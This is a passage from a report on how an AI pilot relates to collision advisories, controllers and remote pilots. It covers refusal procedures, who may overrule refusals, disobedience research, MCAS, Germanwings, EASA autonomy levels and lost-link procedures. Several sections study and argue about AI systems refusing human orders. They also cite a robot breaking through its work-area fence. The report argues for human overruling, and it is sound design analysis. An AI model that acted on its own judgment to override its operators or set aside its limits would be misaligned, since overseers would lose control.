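The evidence for automatic response is mixed. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports tests in which pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. Perhaps pilots took over because the autopilot seemed to be flying towards the danger. An AI pilot would not override the advisory for that reason unless its designers let its own harm check cancel it. They should not allow this,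 except for the stall, wind shear and terrain warnings that already take precedence.

### When the remote pilot's command arrives late

Collision avoidance standards now cover aircraft with nobody aboard. ACAS X, the newer family of systems, looks up the best advisory in precomputed tables. Its version for larger unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can command turns as well as climbs and descents, and can coordinate with TCAS on crewed aircraft. The American and European avionics standards bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, published a standard for ACAS Xu in 2020. Another version, ACAS sXu, is for small drones.

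Such an aircraft can respond without its remote pilot, but its designers may want the remote pilot to handle less urgent conflicts. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, studied how long the aircraft can safely wait for a command. They assumed a round-trip delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds on the command link. Two aircraft closing at the same speed as those at Überlingen would get two nautical miles closer in ten seconds.

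Their software sits between the remote pilot and the onboard system that detects and avoids traffic. Before the flight, it calculates a "wait map" showing how long the aircraft can wait in each situation, given the other aircraft's position, speed and heading and the ways it might manoeuvre. The calculation gives each second of waiting this reward:

reward = 1 − min(1,220 / *h*, 122 / *v*)

Here *h* is the horizontal distance at which the aircraft would pass each other, and *v* is their vertical separation, both in metres. Evasive action has a reward of 0. If the aircraft would pass 2,440 metres apart horizontally and 61 metres vertically, waiting has a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the horizontal distance is only 610 metres, the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The software also counts expected future rewards, so it can act before the reward for waiting turns negative.

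In flight, the software works as follows:

1. If no command has arrived, it waits as long as the map allows at least four seconds and it predicts no loss of safe distance in the near future. Otherwise the onboard system takes over.
2. If a command arrives and is still safe, the aircraft carries it out.
3. If the command is no longer safe, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre in the same direction, such as a sharper left turn.
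4. If there is none, it tries the same plane, so a right turn could replace a left turn. If that fails too, it accepts any safe manoeuvre.

Tabassum and Bai tested this in 10,000 simulated encounters, using a computer model as the remote pilot. When the delay varied around an average of five seconds, the number of times the software gave control to the onboard system for lack of a command fell from 87,153 to 10,278. The aircraft received 16% more of the pilot's commands before the onboard system acted. When the software had to replace an unsafe command, the replacement matched both the plane and the direction of the pilot's intended manoeuvre 84% of the time on average, and only the plane the rest of the time.

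There were no near mid-air collisions with or without the software, but the measured probability of losing the safe distance rose by about 19%, from 2.36 to 2.81 in 10 million per flight hour. The researchers call both risks "remote" on an FAA scale, but their calculation does not support this. They divided the share of simulated moments at which the aircraft were too close by the total number of simulated hours, so running twice as many similar encounters would have halved the result. The figures are useful only for comparing the set-ups.

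The study shows that an aircraft can include a remote pilot in its decisions, even when the pilot responds late, with what looks like a small reduction in safety. It doesn't show that including the pilot makes the flight safer, since the onboard system also avoided every near-collision by itself. Waiting for the pilot may still be worthwhile if the pilot knows something the sensors can't detect, or if it makes the aircraft easier to supervise.

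Once a resolution advisory begins, the AI pilot should stop waiting for the remote pilot's commands or blending them with the advisory. If the remote pilot takes five seconds to react and the link adds ten, waiting uses up 15 of the 35 seconds available. Blending would be even more dangerous if it replaced a coordinated climb with the descent the remote pilot wanted, because the other aircraft may be descending too. Designers can let the remote pilot choose the manoeuvre before the advisory begins, but after that the command link should not be able to reverse the advisory.

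### One order of precedence for everyone

The order of precedence among the advisory, the controller and the remote pilot must be settled before the flight and be the same for all aircraft, whether people or software fly them. If an AI pilot chose which one to obey case by case, the other aircraft could not predict its choice, even if it usually chose well. The coordinated advisory works because each aircraft moves away from where the other is going, and an exception by one aircraft can undo that.

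In a conflict with other traffic, the AI pilot's order of precedence should be:

1. warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain;
2. the resolution advisory;
3. the controller's clearance, unless the remote pilot, as pilot in command, departs from it for safety;
4. the remote pilot's other commands, which need a new clearance if they conflict with the current one.

In the example at the start, the AI pilot climbs at once, reports the advisory to the controller and delays the turn the remote pilot asked for until the system announces "clear of conflict". By then the request is probably out of date, so the AI pilot asks the remote pilot whether the turn is still necessary.

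This order has limits, because the system can issue an advisory when there is no real danger. It does not receive controllers' clearances, so if an aircraft is climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 feet below another, the system may predict a collision even though the aircraft is about to level off. Airbus has a second function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. False advisories can also come from a transponder that reports the wrong altitude or from interference. In March 2025, several crews approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport received advisories when there was no aircraft nearby.

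The AI pilot usually cannot identify a false advisory in five seconds. Following one moves the aircraft several hundred feet from where the controller expects it, which could create a conflict with a third aircraft. Ignoring a real one could cause a collision within half a minute. The AI pilot should therefore follow the advisory, watch for other traffic and report the suspected fault afterwards.

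Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% of airline flights spent five minutes or more with the collision avoidance system set to give only traffic advisories, and that the system was not working at all on 1.4%. The system also cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so the AI pilot still needs its own sensors and the controller.

A common rule spreads any flaw in the logic to every aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that two problems with version 7.0 could together cause a collision in European airspace every three years. One of them occurred at Überlingen, where the logic kept telling the Boeing to descend although the Tupolev was descending too. In a simulation for the BFU's investigation, a modified version reversed the advisories, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the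 new one. Version 7.1 included fixes for both problems. Correcting the logic keeps the aircraft coordinated, whereas letting each pilot decide when to distrust it would bring back the disagreement that caused the collision.

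## Refusing an order, and who may overrule the refusal

An AI pilot refuses an order when it understands the order and deliberately decides not to carry it out. A refusal is safe only if the controller hears about it at once. If an AI pilot is told to descend to 31,000 feet, decides not to and says nothing, the controller may soon clear another aircraft into the level it was supposed to leave. Designers also have to decide who, if anyone, may overrule a refusal, either by forcing the aircraft to carry out the order or by taking control from the AI pilot.

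### The refusal procedure

Once the danger in an order exceeds the refusal threshold, the AI pilot should:

1. say "unable" and name the order it is refusing;
2. give the reason in a word or two, such as "traffic" or "terrain";
3. offer an alternative that has already passed the harm check;
4. state what the aircraft will do in the meantime;
5. declare an emergency if necessary;
6. record everything.

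The first four steps fit into one radio message that takes about eight seconds to say: "Unable flight level 310, traffic below. Can accept flight level 340. Maintaining flight level 350, Northline 415." Without the third sentence, the controller could not tell whether the aircraft was about to descend to 34,000 feet on its own.

An AI pilot can usually refuse an instruction without declaring an emergency, because the controller will accept its alternative or suggest another. If the controller insists and the danger remains, the AI pilot should declare an emergency. The emergency justifies departing from the instruction, and once it is declared, the controller knows to move other aircraft out of the way. "Mayday" means grave and imminent danger, and "pan-pan" means a less serious but urgent problem. If an AI pilot used either word merely to win an argument, controllers would soon take it less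 seriously.

The record should let an investigator judge the refusal afterwards. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine must justify a refusal by showing why it could not have decided otherwise, as well as why it decided as it did. For the descent, the AI pilot would store the order, the sensor readings, and its estimates of the danger of obeying and of each alternative. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA also demand that investigators be able to reconstruct what a human operator saw at any given time, so the record should include the remote pilot's screen.

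### Working out what the controller wants

The choice of alternative depends on the purpose of the order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* sets out a five-step model, which Mirsky and Stone developed for robots that guide blind people. The model applies to the descent as follows.

| Step | Guide robot | AI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Global objectives | Keep the person safe | Avoid harming anyone |
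| Local objectives | Cross the road | Reach 31,000 feet |
| Plan recognition | The person means to cross here, now | The controller probably wants 35,000 feet empty |
| Consistency check | A car is coming | There is traffic at 33,000 feet |
| Mediation | Wait, or suggest another crossing | Refuse, and offer 34,000 feet |

The refusal procedure is a form of mediation, and it works better if the AI pilot can infer why the controller gave the order, which is called plan recognition. If the controller wants 35,000 feet empty, offering 34,000 feet solves the problem. If the controller wants the aircraft lower because it is nearing its destination, a turn away from the traffic followed by a full descent would be a better offer. The AI pilot may guess wrong, so it should use the guess only to choose an alternative, never as a reason to refuse.

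A guide robot that follows the model considers the plan behind an order, so it might object to a safe turn if the route leads to a crossing the person cannot manage. Similarly, an AI pilot that receives a new route should object straight away if the fifth waypoint lies inside a storm, even if the first four are safe.

Mirsky's examples of disobedience by highly autonomous machines go further, such as a warehouse robot that might break through the fence around its work area to carry explosives away from a fire. That may be right for the warehouse, but an AI pilot should not treat its own limits this way. The rules on who may overrule it would protect nobody if it could set them aside whenever it thought the reason good enough.

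### What the disobedience benchmark measured

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, which tests whether robots can refuse dangerous orders without losing people's trust. A simulated person gives a simulated robot a series of orders, and the robot sees only a noisy estimate of how risky each one is. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion.

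The researchers trained robots by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. A block stopped one version, called masked, from complying when the risk was high. The researchers tested the robots with the kinds of people used in training, and with unfamiliar people under altered conditions, such as noisier risk estimates.

| | Standard robot, familiar | Standard robot, unfamiliar | Masked robot, familiar | Masked robot, unfamiliar |
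|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky orders obeyed with harm resulting | 1.7% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| Refusals per episode | 14.2 | 27.9 | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Simulated trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

These figures show that masking only reduces unsafe compliance, although the abstract says it "eliminates" it. They also understate how often the robots took risks, because the measure leaves out risky orders that happened to cause no harm, which is why a robot that obeyed everything scored about 70% rather than 100%. Higher trust isn't always better. Kuzmenko and Shvai put a balanced level of trust at about 0.7, so the simulated people trusted the familiar robots too much.

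The most useful result for an AI pilot is that a robot apparently becomes worse at both obeying and refusing when it cannot ask for clarification or propose alternatives. Without those options, the standard robot's harmful compliance with familiar people rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and its score for refusing the right orders, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

The researchers also asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate written examples of robots' responses to dangerous requests. On a scale of 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 for robots that complied, 6.11 for those that refused with concern and 6.20 for those that refused and suggested something safer. But every refusal gave a reason, so we can't tell how much the reasons added to trust. Every request was also clearly risky, so nobody rated a needless refusal, the kind controllers would resent most. An AI pilot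 can leave out the expressions of concern, since a controller with fifteen aircraft on the frequency needs the safer alternative more.

### Which refusals a human may overrule

Slavkovik and colleagues sort refusals by reason and say which ones the person who gave the order may overrule. The aircraft examples below are this report's own.

| Reason for the refusal | May the person overrule it? | Example in aviation |
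|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | A climb beyond the engines' power |
| Danger to the person giving the order | Yes | A test pilot, alone over the sea, wants to fly closer to a stall |
| Danger to others | No | A remote pilot orders a descent through traffic |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | Rescuers want an empty drone to search inside thick smoke |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | An operator wants a noisy route over a hospital at night |
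| Inefficient | In an emergency | A drone must abandon its deliveries to carry blood |

The reasoning is that people may accept a risk to themselves but not on behalf of bystanders. Whoever overrules a refusal must also show their authority to do so and accept the liability. Slavkovik and colleagues want a structured dialogue before anyone overrules an ethical or legal objection.

Their paper is not quite consistent about danger to the person giving the order. In the table, that person may overrule the refusal, but according to an earlier passage, people should have no choice when obeying would seriously harm them or someone else. Its example is a blind person telling a robot guide dog to cross in front of a car. The difference may be that the blind person does not know about the car, whereas the surgeon in another of the paper's examples understands the risk of an operation and wants to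 proceed. On that reading, a person could overrule the refusal only after the machine had explained the danger.

Passengers should be able to ask for a diversion, but not to overrule a refusal. The authority table does not include them. In an air taxi with nobody at the controls, the orders come from people on the ground, so the passengers count as "others" and the remote pilot cannot accept a risk for them. A passenger who is willing to fly through a storm to reach a hospital can accept that risk only for himself or herself, not for a child in the next seat or the people below.

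People on the ground get the firmest protection, since they have not agreed to the flight and usually don't know about it. If an empty drone is over the sea with no other aircraft nearby, an order can endanger only the drone, and its owner should be free to sacrifice it. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whose machine it is to damage. A controller doesn't own the drone, but should still be able to order it to ditch so that a rescue helicopter can pass, because the helicopter's crew would otherwise be in danger. Over a city, the same drone could hurt someone when it came down, so no one should be able to order it to fly until its battery dies.

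The row on illegal orders does not suit aviation, because it would let a dispatcher who accepts liability make the aircraft turn towards Valencia without a clearance. The authority table should take precedence over that row.

A larger difficulty is that the scheme relies on the machine being right about the danger. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines make mistakes, but a refusal meant to protect others would stand even if the traffic below were a false radar return. Aircraft already carry machines that limit or overrule their pilots, so there is some evidence of how often this helps and how it goes wrong.

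### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The clearest success is Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts crashes by comparing the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, the pilots had often lost consciousness under high g-forces, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

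Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is probably older, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) gives nine aircraft and ten pilots. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 pilot deaths caused by flying into the ground, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

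A count of saves does not include the times the system pulls up needlessly. These nuisance activations are a particular concern because fighter pilots deliberately fly low, and avoiding them is one reason the system waits until the last instant to pull up.

The system mostly takes control from people who aren't exercising it at the time. It also has a pilot override, so it doesn't settle who should have the final say in a real disagreement.

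### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airliners with computerised controls limit how far the pilot can push the aircraft. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will not exceed 67 degrees of bank or, with its flaps up, a load of 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. It also limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, to prevent a stall. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but the pilot can bank further by using enough force.

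Hard limits help when a pilot has no attention to spare. After an A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, US accident investigators noted that the captain could pull the stick fully back just before landing on the Hudson River without risking a stall. All 155 people on board survived. Supporters of soft limits can point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, twice the normal design limit, which damaged the aircraft but did not destroy it. A defender of hard limits would reply that such limits might have prevented the dive.

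A hard limit can act wrongly when its sensors fail. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 was climbing away from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. The computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. The software then applied its rule for an aircraft close to a stall and lowered the nose. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the captain had to keep pulling back to hold it level. After consulting engineers on the ground, the crew switched off part of the air data system, which removed the hard limit, and flew on to Munich.

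So there was a way to override even a hard limit, though it was obscure. The incident also shows that agreement between two sensors is weak evidence if the same ice can disable both.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX accidents, acted on even less evidence, because it used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. It was meant to make the aircraft handle like older 737s at high angles of attack. When the sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch.

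On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered the software more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157.

Pilots could overrule MCAS by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed had done this and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the failure set off several other warnings at once. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but by then they were flying too fast to turn the wheel that moved the tail by hand. After they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

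People therefore have to know about an override and be able to use it in the time and conditions they will face. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says more generally that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in 2020 after Boeing changed the MCAS software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once per event, and its input is limited so that the pilots can always counteract it with the control column alone. All three changes would suit an AI pilot's refusals. In particular, once someone has validly overruled a refusal, the AI pilot should not refuse the same order again on the same evidence.

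### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet over southern France when the captain left the cockpit. The copilot locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's 2016 final report concluded that the copilot had acted deliberately.

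He was a licensed pilot at the controls of his own flight, so his command would have passed any check of identity, responsibility and powers. The hard limits did not stop him either, because a steady descent into a mountain exceeds none of them. The terrain warning sounded near the end but could not take control of the aircraft.

An AI pilot's harm check would have compared 100 feet with the height of the Alps and refused to descend. But the copilot would presumably have overruled the refusal if he could have done so alone. Auto GCAS would have had the same weakness, because the pilot can override it. This is the best argument for refusals that no single person can overrule.

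The cockpit door complicates that argument. Airlines had fitted reinforced doors after the attacks of September 2001, and the person inside could block the emergency entry code in case a hijacker had obtained it. Nobody outside could override the block, and the captain tried to break in but failed, so the door protected the person it should have stopped.

Days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed this in 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own risk assessments.

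### How much authority EASA would give the machine

EASA's scale describes how authority is divided between AI systems and people. The sublevels below come from EASA's March 2024 concept paper, and Level 0 comes from its September 2026 summary.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Not applicable |
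| 1A | Helps a person gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under a person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under a person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

At Level 2, the user can intervene in every action. At Level 3A, the user can override the system only when necessary for safety. EASA's example is someone who watches a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 3B, nobody can override the system, so a refusal would be final.

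An AI pilot with a remote pilot on call would probably be at Level 3A. The level depends on the most authority the system can ever have, so an aircraft that sometimes flies with no one able to intervene would always be at Level 3B. The 2024 scheme applies only to systems that use machine learning, so it would not cover Auto GCAS or MCAS, although both can take control from a pilot.

None of this is binding yet. EASA's first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March, and a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The 2024 paper defines Level 3 but leaves the guidance for it to a later concept paper, which EASA (2026) released in draft for comment in June. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the draft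 and describes two kinds of oversight for this level. In the first, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In the second, a separate oversight system does the monitoring instead of a person, which would mean one machine overruling another.

Approval may be many years away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first exclude machine learning from the most safety-critical functions, which would rule out most of an AI pilot's work.

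### The pilots' case for human command

Pilots' associations object to the upper half of this scale. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, want AI only to present options, with its level of confidence in each. The pilot would choose an option and start any action, and could override any automation that receives input from AI. The ECA told Halldale that rules should not grant AI "operational authority, even limited," in safety-critical work.

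ECA and IFALPA's strongest argument is that as long as pilots are responsible for the outcome, they need a matching degree of control. They also warn that people who share authority may act to protect themselves from blame instead of choosing the best outcome. The associations represent people whose jobs are at stake, but that does not make the argument wrong. The 737 MAX crews are a good example of pilots who were responsible for an aircraft without enough knowledge or control of it.

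Supporters of automatic intervention can reply that an unconscious pilot cannot choose from a list of options, and that the F-16 pilots Auto GCAS saved would have died if the system had waited for them to start the manoeuvre. They can add that the repaired MCAS still acts automatically. On this view, Boeing's mistake was to let the software act on the evidence of one sensor and to hide the software from the crew, and the remedy was to give it better evidence to act on.

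The pilots have a good answer on Auto GCAS, because its override leaves the final decision with a human. They also have a good answer on Germanwings, where human command failed because one person held all of it. The captain was trying to save the aircraft and would probably have succeeded if the cockpit door had opened.

That answer supports human authority, but not the authority of any one human. It also assumes a second person close enough to act. With nobody aboard, everyone who could overrule the AI pilot is connected to it only by radio, and may have the same incomplete information. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) argues that aviation must define the authority under which such machines operate, as well as certify the machines.

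### One person or two

A rough calculation shows what the power to overrule might gain and cost. It starts from the two harm checks compared earlier. Over 10 million orders, both rightly refuse 99 dangerous ones. The accurate check also refuses 10 safe orders, and the crude one refuses 10,000. The other figures are invented:

- a remote pilot overrules 90% of the needless refusals and, by mistake, 5% of the justified ones;
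- every dangerous order that the aircraft then carries out causes a collision;
- a needless refusal that stands has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a collision in dense traffic, and a 1 in a million chance in quiet airspace;
- if two people must agree, they make their mistakes independently.

| | One person: collisions caused | One person: collisions prevented | Two people: collisions caused | Two people: collisions prevented |
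|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate check, dense traffic | 5 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Crude check, dense traffic | 5 | 180 | 0.25 | 162 |
| Crude check, quiet airspace | 5 | 0.009 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

Requiring two people to overrule a refusal keeps 90% of the benefit and removes 95% of the harm. It would also stop a lone saboteur, a case the calculation leaves out. With an accurate check, the best policy on these figures is to let nobody overrule the refusal. The same holds for a crude check in quiet airspace, because a needless refusal there does so little harm. In dense traffic, the power to overrule a crude check is essential, though an aircraft with such a check should not be flying in dense traffic.

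Nobody knows how accurate a new check is until it has been used on a great many flights. Boeing, for example, did not expect MCAS to fail as it did. It therefore seems sensible to start by letting two people together overrule the AI pilot's refusals, and to consider removing that power only after years of records show that the refusals were nearly always right.

For an AI pilot, the rules could be:

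- **Only the aircraft or its cargo is at risk.** The operator or the remote pilot may overrule the refusal alone, provided the order breaks no clearance.
- **Other people are at risk.** Nobody may overrule the refusal by accepting the risk for them. Two authorised people may overrule it together if they have evidence that the AI pilot has the facts wrong.
- **The AI pilot's own sensors disagree, or its harm check has failed.** The remote pilot may take control alone.

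Taking manual control has to follow the same rules as overruling a refusal. Otherwise, if the AI pilot refused an order to descend, the remote pilot could switch to manual control and fly the descent anyway.

The two people should have different sources of information. They could be the remote pilot and the controller for traffic, or the remote pilot and one of the operator's engineers for a suspected fault in the aircraft. Getting them to agree may take a minute, so an urgent refusal will usually stand. Meanwhile, the controller can often turn the other aircraft instead.

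Suppose an AI pilot refuses to descend from 35,000 feet because its radar shows an aircraft at 33,000 feet, and the remote pilot suspects a false return. The controller's screen shows nothing there, and the AI pilot's camera has a clear view and shows empty sky, so the radar return is the only evidence of danger. The remote pilot and the controller both confirm the descent. The AI pilot records their names and reasons, then begins the descent while still searching with the camera. If the camera had also shown an aircraft there, the AI pilot would have continued to refuse.

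## What the aircraft does when no orders can reach it

If the radio and the command link both fail, nobody can give the AI pilot an order or overrule its refusals. It still has to obey its last valid clearance and then follow its filed flight plan, because controllers are moving other aircraft on the assumption that it will. The FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, part of the agency's manual for pilots, explains that controllers assume a silent aircraft is following the regulation for failed radios. If the AI pilot took a quicker route to the airport, it could fly into airspace that a controller had just given to another aircraft.

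### Crewed aircraft with failed radios

In clear weather, an American pilot whose radio fails must continue visually and land as soon as practicable. In cloud, the regulation in eCFR's *IFR operations* (IFR stands for instrument flight rules) settles the rest of the flight:

1. **Route.** The pilot flies the route in the last clearance. If a controller was steering the aircraft by headings, the pilot flies straight to the point or route that the headings were meant to reach. Without an assigned route, the pilot flies the one the controller said to expect or, failing that, the filed one.
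2. **Altitude.** On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight there, and any that the controller said to expect.
3. **Time.** The pilot starts the approach as close as possible to the time the controller gave for a further clearance or, without one, to the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. The rule differs slightly if the clearance ends somewhere other than the start of an approach.

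Suppose the last assigned altitude was 7,000 feet, and the minimum altitudes on the next three parts of the route are 5,000, 9,000 and 6,000 feet. The pilot flies them at 7,000, 9,000 and 7,000 feet. A controller with the same chart can work out these altitudes without hearing from the aircraft.

The pilot also sets the transponder to 7600, the code for radio failure. ICAO's procedure uses the same code, according to *Communication Failure*, a guidance article for controllers. The procedure requires an aircraft near a controlled aerodrome to watch for visual signals.

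Sometimes only the aircraft's transmitter has failed. The FAA's *Control Actions*, part of its orders to controllers, tells controllers to broadcast clearances by any available means and to ask the aircraft to acknowledge by turning or using its transponder. An AI pilot that can receive but not transmit should therefore keep obeying. After five minutes without contact, controllers must treat the flight as suspicious and report it, which could lead to an interception.

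The FAA admits that no regulation can cover every case and expects pilots to use good judgement where the rules fall short. For an AI pilot, designers have to make more of these choices in advance. The clear-weather rule makes an aircraft harder to predict, because a controller can't always tell whether it is in cloud. An aircraft with nobody aboard would be more predictable if it always followed the instrument procedure, though in the United States that would need the FAA's agreement.

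### Losing the command link

An AI pilot that loses its command link may still be able to talk to air traffic controllers, depending on whether it can use the radio by itself.

| What has failed | Who can still give orders | Code | What the aircraft follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio contact with controllers | The remote pilot, who can telephone the controllers | 7600 | Clearances that the remote pilot relays, otherwise the radio-failure procedure |
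| Command link | Controllers, if the AI pilot can understand and answer them | 7400 | Controllers' instructions if possible, otherwise a preset route |
| Both | Nobody | Probably 7400 | A preset route |

Transponder code 7400 means that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its control link. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, on the UK's adoption of the code, explains that 7600 would wrongly imply that a pilot still had control. CANSO's *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) adds that an aircraft using 7400 can still signal a worse problem, such as an engine failure. A controller who sees 7400 will expect the aircraft to fly its preset route, so an AI pilot that can still take instructions should announce on the radio that it can.

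Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study, describe what happens after a link begins to fail:

1. The aircraft waits to see whether the link recovers. A 2020 working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft proposes 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and four minutes elsewhere.
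2. If the link is still down, the aircraft sets 7400 and generally continues on its current route for a fixed time, so that controllers can prepare.
3. It then follows its lost-link procedure, which may be the original route, a hold or a diversion.
4. If the link returns, the remote pilot and the controllers agree on how to get the aircraft back to normal operations.

DO-400, published in 2023 by the American standards body RTCA, gives more specific guidance for arrivals. Under this guidance, the aircraft flies to the end of its last clearance and completes any published arrival route it has joined. It then goes to the initial approach fix, where the approach in its flight plan begins, flies the approach and lands.

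The FAA's *UAS Lost Link*, a notice to controllers, says that a lost-link procedure should include at least the route, altitudes, holding points, communications, and places to end the flight deliberately if the aircraft can't be recovered. Controllers must have this information at their desks. The remote pilot usually talks to controllers through the aircraft's own radio, so losing the link cuts off that conversation too. An FAA advisory committee recommended in its *Final ARC Recommendations Report* (2019) that the flight plan list the ground station's telephone number.

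These procedures are not yet settled international law. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* noted that the FAA had yet to formally consider DO-400. ICAO's rules for remotely piloted aircraft may also take effect later than November 2026, the date the Law Commission gives. Diotalevi, who represents the controllers' federation IFATCA on ICAO's panel, reported in 2024 that ICAO had postponed them to November 2028. According to IFATCA's report this year, the panel approved the last of its proposed rules and amendments in March.

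### How much warning controllers need

In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) tested how controllers handled lost links in an FAA simulation of high-altitude traffic. The controllers received the aircraft's lost-link route one or four minutes after the lost-link code, 7400, appeared, and the aircraft made its first turn two or four minutes after they received the route. They could tolerate waiting four minutes for the route but preferred one. They wanted at least four minutes between receiving the route and the first turn. When they had only two, the aircraft often turned before they had entered its new route in their computer.

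Suppose an aircraft away from airports waits four minutes before setting 7400, its new route reaches the controller a minute later, and the controller then has four minutes to prepare. The aircraft has to fly its old route for all nine minutes, which is 24 nautical miles at 160 knots. It also can't determine when the controller received the new route. Storing the route at the controller's desk before take-off, as the FAA notice requires, removes most of that uncertainty.

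### Why predictability can matter more than the best route

Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 arrivals at Fort Worth Alliance, a cargo airport near Dallas, among recorded traffic from a morning in January 2022. They counted how many other aircraft each arrival came too close to, meaning within 1,000 feet vertically and five nautical miles horizontally.

| Arriving from | Median, original route | Median, standard lost-link route | Median, detour |
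|---|---|---|---|
| Lubbock | 4 | 4 | Not tested |
| Austin | 6 | 4 | Not tested |
| Little Rock | 6 | 4 | Not tested |
| Shreveport | 7 | 8 | 4 |

The recorded aircraft couldn't react, so these figures show how many aircraft someone would have had to move, not how many would have come close to colliding. The standard route from Shreveport was the easiest to predict but also the most disruptive, because it ran straight across the busiest airspace and over Dallas-Fort Worth International. Going around that airspace halved the median.

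Having fewer conflicts is a good reason to choose a route before the flight, but a weak one for letting the AI pilot switch to it after the link fails. Suppose the published route conflicts with four aircraft and the AI pilot finds one that conflicts with only two. A controller who knows the published route can turn all four aircraft away several minutes ahead. A controller who doesn't know about the new route may not notice a problem until the AI pilot turns unexpectedly towards one of the two aircraft on it. The AI pilot should leave the published route only to avoid a danger that its harm check detects, and then rejoin it.

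### The King Air that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system that chooses an airport, flies there and lands if the pilot cannot. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on oxygen masks. According to the operator's statement in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025), the emergency descent and landing systems engaged automatically when the air in the cabin became too thin. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely. Garmin's first statement, which AIN also quotes, confirmed the activation and landing but gave no technical details.

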